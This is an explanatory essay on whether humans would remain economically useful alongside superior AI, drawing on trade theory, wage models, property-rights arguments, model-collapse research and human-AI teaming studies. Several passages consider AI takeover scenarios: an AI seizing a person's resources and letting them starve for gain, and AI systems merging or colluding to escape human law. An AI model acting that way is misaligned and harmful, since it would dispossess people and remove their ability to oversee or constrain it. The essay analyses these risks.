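A person can be worse than an AI at every task and still be useful. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 machine parts or write 100 reports in an hour, while a person can make 5 parts or write 1 report. To write a report, the AI gives up 10 parts and the person gives up 5, so the person has a comparative advantage in reports. If the person writes one, the AI can use the hundredth of an hour it saves to make 10 more parts, so the person's hour is worth up to 10 parts.

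Whether that is enough depends on upkeep. The table assumes that the resources which keep the person alive could run the AI instead.

| AI's speed | How long an hour's upkeep could run the AI | Cost of upkeep, in parts | Value of the person's hour, in parts | Net value, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5% of an hour | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| As above | 1% of an hour | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| As above | 2% of an hour | 20 | 10 | −10 |
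| Ten times faster at both tasks | 0.5% of an hour | 50 | 10 | −40 |

The break-even point is 1 percent because the person writes reports at 1 percent of the AI's speed. In general, a person pays their way if

*p* ÷ *q* > *u*

where *p* is the person's hourly output in the task at which they come closest to the AI, *q* is the AI's hourly output in that task, and *u* is the share of an hour for which the person's upkeep could run the AI.

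In the last row, the person is as productive as before and still has a comparative advantage in reports. But the land and energy they live on could now produce ten times as much, so supporting the person has gone from a net gain to a large net loss.

Upkeep also has to cover the hours when people aren't working. Even without weekends off, someone who works 8 hours a day for 40 years of an 80-year life works one hour in six. If each hour of life uses resources that could run the AI for 0.25 percent of an hour, the upkeep for each hour of work is six times that, or 1.5 percent, which is above the break-even point.

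Trade theory doesn't guarantee that people can cover this cost. It shows that both sides gain if the person sells reports for between 5 and 10 parts each, because the person could make only 5 parts instead of a report, while the AI would give up 10 to write one itself. If living costs 20 parts an hour, the person can't survive with or without trade. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, "not what anyone gets paid".

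### When people and AI need the same resources

The best-known argument that people could still earn a good living comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that AI needs computing power, which people don't use and which will always be limited.

In Smith's example, an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering instead. A human doctor produces $200 by seeing the same patient. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce in other work, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

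Many readers objected that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for computing, so using AI for its least valuable tasks will still mean giving up a better use of it.

This is a good answer to the claim that people would have nothing useful to do, but it doesn't show that they could afford to eat. Smith recognises that the argument depends on what limits the supply of AI. If the limit is something only AI uses, such as chip factories, feeding a person doesn't reduce the supply of AI, and *u* in the formula above is close to zero. If more energy can be turned into more computing, AI owners could bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford fuel or food. He points out that agribusiness already uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

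Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* about two years later with a preface stressing that good jobs are possible rather than certain. He now describes the essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need. Such laws could work, but people's livelihoods would then depend on limits on AI as well as on their own usefulness.

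Horses show what can happen without such protection. They kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers fell sharply. According to Smith, this was mainly because city land and human effort had become more valuable in other uses than in keeping horses.

People differ from horses in ways that may help them. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* quotes the argument that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, can use new technology to become more productive, and control the wealth that AI will create. The last point is probably the strongest, because horses never owned any wealth. The other two are less convincing if AI can do every task, including the new ones that technology creates.

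Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. But he points out that the theory assumes both sides' workers continue to exist. It doesn't show that people can produce more with a given amount of land or sunlight than a superintelligence could.

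Yudkowsky estimates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth that light with asking a man worth $170 billion for $77. The man can afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to. Offering him something in return helps only if he can't get it more cheaply elsewhere.

The worked example shows why a stronger party might prefer taking to trading. Suppose the person owns the resources they live on and sells the AI a report every hour for 7 parts, which gains the AI 3 parts an hour. If upkeep is 0.5 percent, the AI would gain 5 parts an hour by seizing the resources for its own use, and 10 by using them to feed the person and taking the reports without paying. If upkeep is 2 percent, it would gain 20 parts an hour by seizing the resources and letting the person starve, which is more than it would gain by feeding the person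 and taking the reports. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues more generally that nobody has to pay people if they can force them to work or take what they own.

These figures leave out any losses from a fight, and they assume that the AI wants more parts and doesn't care what happens to the person. Yudkowsky says he is talking about superintelligences that don't care about us. His argument shows that gains from trade aren't enough to protect people from such systems, but it doesn't show whether anyone will build them.

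### What would happen to wages?

Economists have also modelled what people would earn if they could still trade freely but AI could do all their work. Many call such AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. In their model, the economy needs every task, so while only people can do some of them, more machines can make human work more valuable. Wages can keep rising if machines take over the remaining tasks slowly enough for investment to keep up. Once machines can do everything, an extra worker adds no more than an extra unit of capital, and wages fall to that level.

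They simulated several futures:

- If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both grow by roughly 2 percent a year.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages first rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up.
- If this takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse and begin to recover around year nine.

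With the values Korinek and Suh used, wages fall by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output per worker to 0.5 under full automation. Output then grows by 18 percent a year, doubling about every four years, while wages stay flat.

Limited land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such resources earned a tenth of all income, wages peaked after about 10 years, even though there were always some tasks that only people could do. After about 25 years, labour was no longer scarcer than capital. In this version, wages eventually fall to the return investors need to keep replacing worn-out machines, which is 0.14 with the same discount and depreciation rates.

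A society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even if machines could do all work. This depends on customers or governments wanting a person in the role and being able to pay for one. Human customers might pay for a person, but an AI without that preference would have no reason to.

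In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful-sounding conclusion, that after AGI people would earn at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. This is the general form of the break-even calculation above, where the person's hour saves 1 percent of an AI's hour, or 10 parts. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, also corrects a common misunderstanding about comparative advantage by pointing out that a much larger trading partner still does some of every essential task itself. The AI would write reports too, and each human report would only save it from writing one more.

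Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because it isn't worth the computing power to automate. But this wouldn't lead to higher wages, because performers who charged more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them would be replaced.

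Restrepo finds that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. But his pre-AGI economy has no computing power, and his model assumes that only people and computing limit output. Real workers in such a zone would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument no longer holds in that case, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

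His result is also compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. If we remove all the machines from their model, people earn 0.5 units each, the same as after full automation. Workers could therefore be no worse off than in a world without machines and still lose almost two-thirds of their current earnings.

People's share of total income would shrink in any case. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that all the world's computers can do about 10^21. If computing grew a billionfold, 8 billion people would add less than 1 percent to the total, even at the upper estimate. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed".

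A small share of a huge economy could still be a comfortable income. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why it might not be. In a standard model of the economy, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*L* is the amount of labour, including AI workers. *K* is capital, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output.

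Suppose *a* is 0.6 and AI increases the supply of labour a hundredfold. If nothing else changes, wages fall to about 16 percent of their former level. If capital also grows a hundredfold and *c* is 0.1, wages fall only to 63 percent, and technology would have to improve by 58 percent to restore them. Each further hundredfold increase in labour and capital would require another 58 percent improvement. Barnett argues that technology can't keep improving forever, since even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

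In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below what people need to live, because some workers would starve and the resulting shortage of labor would push wages back up. AI workers remove this floor because they could keep multiplying until wages barely covered the cost of running them, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are guesses informed by the model rather than results from it. He thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI, because AI would also speed up construction and research. The long-run argument is stronger, because it assumes only that some essential resource is fixed, that technology has limits and that AI workers keep multiplying.

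Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation would push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but make most people much better off through other income, such as investments. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial stake in automation, but they are right to distinguish wages from total income. If AI companies' profits go to human shareholders, those shareholders can live well without working.

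Someone with neither shares nor land would need help from others, such as the universal income or shared public ownership of computing that Restrepo suggests. Both depend on people still controlling the proceeds. Smith worries that AI might eventually demand to own the computers it runs on, in which case the profits would no longer go to people.

### Living on property, like a retiree

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people could live alongside far more capable machines without being useful to them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares this future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees live on what they already own, so they care less than workers about whether the locals value their skills, but they need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thinks even a small share of a vast, rich economy's wealth would give people a comfortable retirement.

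This replaces all three conditions with one. A retired landlord doesn't have to produce more than they eat, be hard to replace, or benefit their tenants by being alive. Old Samburu men get some of the same protection from their herds.

Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009) explains why he expects the property to be safe. Working people could agree to seize retirees' savings, but they don't. The theft would be hard to organise, and afterwards everyone else would worry about being next. Retirees also have friends, relatives and business partners who would warn or defend them. Hanson expects robots to have similar reasons for restraint if they gain power gradually and peacefully, live and trade among people, and settle disputes with us under the same law they use among themselves.

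Suppose people own 1 percent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, and that in a general breakdown the AI systems would lose 60 percent of what they have. If seizing the human share would raise the chance of a breakdown by 2 percentage points, their expected loss would be about 1.2 percent of all wealth, which is more than the 1 percent they would gain. If it would raise the chance by only 1 point, their expected loss would be about 0.6 percent, which is less than the gain. Small human holdings are therefore less tempting to steal, but they are safe only if AI systems believe that taking them would endanger their own property.

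Property wouldn't protect everyone equally even if the law held. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson acknowledges that richer neighbours can outbid people for things in limited supply, such as homes with a sea view. If AI drives up the price of farmland, landowners become richer, but people on fixed incomes may struggle to buy food.

### Who would enforce the law?

A law protects the weak only if someone strong enough is willing to enforce it. Today's retirees can rely on police and courts run by people who have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI systems did most of the work of police, courts and armies, people could not enforce their rights without them, and these systems would not expect to become human.

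Fear of being next is also weaker if the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. If AI systems seized property from all owners who had stopped being productive, older AI systems would be at risk too, but if they seized it only from humans, other AI systems might feel safe. Hanson himself points out that violence is more common between groups that live apart, which is why he wants machines to be integrated into human society.

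*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* raises the further objection that AI systems could cooperate without including people. They might merge, or jointly build a successor that pursues a combination of their goals. A single system might also gain such a lead that it had no rivals and needed no law. Hanson's argument would then fail, because it relies on many separate owners who all have something to lose.

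More recent versions of the argument rely on giving AI systems a stake in the law. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting them own property so that they would have something to lose by rebelling. He argues that the need for stable property rights makes violent seizure unattractive even when it would be easy. He discusses the same proposal in an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), which also covers whether people could be upgraded to remain useful.

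In the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people and AI systems are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma under present law. Each side would do better by disabling the other, whatever the other did, even though a conflict would be very damaging. Letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages would allow both sides to build up many small, profitable exchanges, which they would lose by fighting.

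Repeated exchange protects people only while they have something to sell. In the worked example, the AI's gain of 3 parts an hour from trade was already smaller than what it could gain by taking the person's resources, so trade would be better for the AI only if it would lose more than the difference in a conflict. Assadi's proposal could also protect people who have nothing to sell, if AI systems can't weaken human property rights without weakening their own.

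Hanson accepts that this kind of protection would take work to maintain. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties under legally enforced contracts. He considers this much easier than proving that AI systems, and every system they build, will always have benign values. A commenter on the post objected that property is only a social convention. People have kept such conventions for centuries, but usually among groups that could harm one another if the agreement broke down. People who could no longer do harm would have to rely on AI systems continuing to need the convention among themselves.

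## Would far more capable AI still need what people know?

Knowledge can help support an elder because other people have no easier way to get it. Without writing, it exists only in the memories of living people, and passing it on takes years. The grandfather in the earlier example spent 300 hours teaching one boy to hunt. Teaching ten boys separately would take him 3,000 hours, so people have a reason to feed him as long as some boys still need lessons.

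If someone could record the lessons and copy them at almost no cost, the first 300 hours would serve any number of boys, and nobody would need the grandfather afterwards. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires experts to train AI systems, runs this kind of business. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in Business Insider's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI* that people will teach an AI to do a task "once, so the agent can do it a million times."

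People would therefore stay useful as sources only if they kept supplying knowledge that AI couldn't get more easily another way. The entries in this table are inferences about how likely that is for different kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Could AI get it without living people? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing text, pictures and data | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Unwritten skills | Mostly, from recordings or by trial and error | Low if people are there to ask or film; trial and error can be slow and dangerous |
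| Unrecorded memories of past events | Often not | Low, but someone has to ask before the person dies |
| New observations and experiments | Yes, with instruments and robots | Equipment, energy and time |
| What people want and feel | Only by guessing from old records | Low while people are alive; guesses get worse as people change |

### When AI learns from its own output

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. According to *RePro* (2025), recent forecasts suggest that developers will soon use up the human-written text on the internet. If models can't learn from text that other models write, AI might need people to keep writing.

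Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with a small language model. They trained it on human-written text, had it generate a collection of the same size, trained the next model on that collection, and repeated the process for several generations. They scored the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the human text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models that saw none of this text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also saw a random 10 percent of the original text, scores worsened only slightly.

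When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If none does, and the successor learns only from those sentences, the fact is permanently lost. An oral tradition can lose a story in the same way if the few people who know it never tell it to a child.

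Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't throw away their old data. They repeated the experiment, either replacing the data in each generation or adding the new data to the old. Language models got worse when the data were replaced, but not when the data accumulated. A simple mathematical model shows why. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much as the first, because its data are a shrinking share of the total. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first generation's with replacement and at most 1.55 times with accumulation. However long the process continues, accumulation never raises the error above about 1.64 times.

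The "real" data in the language experiment were children's stories that earlier AI models had written, so the result shows that keeping a good original collection helps, but not that people must have written it. Accumulation also worked less well for pictures of faces, where errors still grew slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image model, errors doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because errors had risen, while another disagreed because errors had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat. Schaeffer also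 worked on the 2024 reply, so this paper isn't an independent check on it.

Other results are less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persisted when researchers mixed real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. But results in simplified mathematical models may not carry over to practice. In large-scale training, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of degradation from mixing natural text with AI rewordings of existing text, although textbook-style synthetic text often did harm. The study covered a single round of training, so it can't rule out damage over many generations.

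Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026) cites experiments in which a checked selection of synthetic data was more useful in some settings than the full human-written set. Shumailov and colleagues' finding still holds for models that learn only from unchecked output, but it no longer supports the broader claim that AI can't learn from AI-written text.

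The usual remedy for model collapse is to keep enough real data in each round of training, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). An archive of old human writing could supply much of that data without anyone writing more. The archive would gradually go out of date, but an AI that can observe the world for itself has other ways to keep up.

### Learning from experience

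Two prominent AI researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), think observation and practice will replace human data as the main source of AI progress. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. Software checked every proof, so the program could learn from its mistakes without mathematicians reading its work.

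Silver and Sutton also argue that human judges can hold AI back. If an expert scores a plan before anyone tries it, the AI learns to produce plans the expert likes, and it can't discover a better one that the expert underrates. They propose scoring results instead, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. They also suggest that AI could make new observations by running telescopes and controlling robotic arms in laboratories.

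Their best examples come from mathematics and games, where a computer can check an answer quickly and exactly. They acknowledge that earlier systems of this type worked in simulations but failed to move on to open-ended problems. Many real-world results also take a long time. To find out whether a drug taken at 40 prevents dementia at 80, an AI may have to wait 40 years, and it would need people to take the drug. A more intelligent AI might find a shortcut, but nobody knows how often.

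Both men now have businesses that depend on these ideas. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was valued at $5 billion. The valuation shows investors' confidence, but not that the method works outside games and mathematics. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far too complex for any simulator, so an AI has to keep learning from the world itself.

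If they are right, AI will always need fresh observations, but people don't have to make them. A farmer is a cheap way to detect a new crop disease only while he is already in the field and asking him costs less than using sensors. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut. On this view, human knowledge contributed a great deal to AI, but the people who supplied it may be of little further use to AI.

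### What developers pay experts for

In early 2026, developers were still buying a lot of human knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor had hired 30,000 contractors the previous year and claimed to pay experts about $2 million a day, at an average of $86 an hour. That is about 23,000 hours of work a day, or about 2,900 people working eight hours each. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths among the contractors.

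Much of the work is judging what AI produces. Contractors use detailed scoring guides to grade a financial memo or a draft legal brief. According to *Mercor*, a profile of the company by Kim, an investment researcher, developers also want experts to compare answers, look for ways to make a model misbehave and build practice tasks. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes another project, in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering PhD-level questions, and OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. One question was how best to test thousands of genetic variants on a budget of under $50,000. Each question took about two hours to answer, so an answer cost about $200.

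This spending is good evidence that written records leave out a lot of what professionals know, or record it in a form that AI can't easily learn from. It doesn't show that the experts will stay in demand. If a $200 answer helps a model with a million later requests, it costs a fiftieth of a cent per request, and the expert earns nothing more. Developers will keep paying only while experts know things the models don't and can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

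The same probably applies to unwritten local knowledge, such as how to read sea ice or where to dig for roots. An AI could learn this by watching people or by having robots practise until they succeed. Memories are different, because practice can't reveal what a woman of 80 saw in a drought 60 years ago if it left no other trace. An AI could learn that only from her, though an interviewer would only have to ask her once.

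### Do people still improve a stronger system?

People could also remain useful by working with AI, if the two together did better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. The table shows the average differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

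| Combination compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people did better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where AI did better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually improved people's results, but people made the AI's results worse where it was already better than they were. In one study of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. When the same researchers tested bird identification, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

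A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so some of the loss may come from letting the weaker partner decide. Combinations did better on creative tasks such as writing, with an average gain of 0.19 over the better partner, but that figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These experiments predate several years of rapid progress in AI. As AI improves, more tasks will fall into the table's last row, but the loss of 0.54 may not apply to newer systems, especially if the AI makes the final decision. The analysis also left out studies that didn't test people and AI separately, which excluded tasks that neither could do without the other. People would add most to those tasks if they knew something the AI couldn't learn any other way.

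Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments let people use any programs they liked during play. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger program from 2013 to compare 850 performances in these tournaments with about as many by computers alone. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 program's moves, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors. On this evidence, people could still contribute something, but their advantage was already small.

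People contributed for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes beating the reigning Russian champion in a 2017 tournament with an opening move that both people and computers had overlooked. He later won the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He reports that strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

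All those draws don't prove that the people add nothing, because each side has a person and a computer, and evenly matched teams may draw. A better test would match a team against the same program running alone. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, an undated forum discussion, a former highly ranked player says that people still help by finding mistakes in opening books, but that this takes a lot of time.

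In chess teams that combined people and programs, the person's job had often been to decide which program to trust when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice. Chess has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of practice games, so people may keep a role for much longer in medicine or law. But the chess record is a reason to doubt that people will still be needed to supervise AI once they are no longer good enough to do the work themselves.

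### Would AI keep people to study them?

An AI might still value people as something to learn about. When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would want humanity to survive because it would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. No experiment can test this yet, so arguments on both sides rest on inference.

People are the only technological civilisation anyone knows of. If an AI killed them all, it could no longer study them to answer questions it hadn't yet thought of, and a cautious AI might avoid a loss it couldn't undo. Supporting some people would also take very little of a superintelligence's resources.

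Information is a much better reason to keep a few people than to keep everyone. A survey of *n* randomly chosen people can estimate what share of a population holds some opinion, with a margin of error of about 1/√*n*. With 10,000 people, that is about one percentage point, even if the population is 8 billion. Keeping all 8 billion would remove that last point of uncertainty but take 800,000 times as much upkeep. Rare traits require larger samples, but 3 million people, less than 0.04 percent of humanity, would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one person with a trait found in one in a million.

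Some events, such as global financial crises, happen only in large societies. An AI that wanted to study them might keep billions of people and interfere as little as possible, to avoid distorting the results. This is probably the best version of the argument. But the AI would have this reason to protect people only while it stayed curious about them and couldn't learn enough from historical records or simulations, which might need less land and energy.

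Being worth studying also doesn't guarantee a good life. Scientists keep mice alive to learn from them, and some of what they learn comes from making the mice ill. An AI studying famine or grief might learn more by causing them than by preventing them.

People's preferences and feelings would be the hardest things for an AI to learn about without them. Silver and Sutton give the examples of someone reporting whether a cake tasted good or how much their head hurts. An AI whose goal was to help people would need such reports for as long as people and their circumstances kept changing. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of this feedback could guide a large amount of the AI's independent learning.

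However, this knowledge is useful to an AI only if the AI cares about people or needs something from them. While people own property or can cause trouble, even an indifferent AI may have reason to learn what they will buy or what would make them resist. If people lose both their property and their ability to cause trouble, their preferences matter only to an AI that already cares about them, so the usefulness of knowing those preferences can't make an AI start caring.
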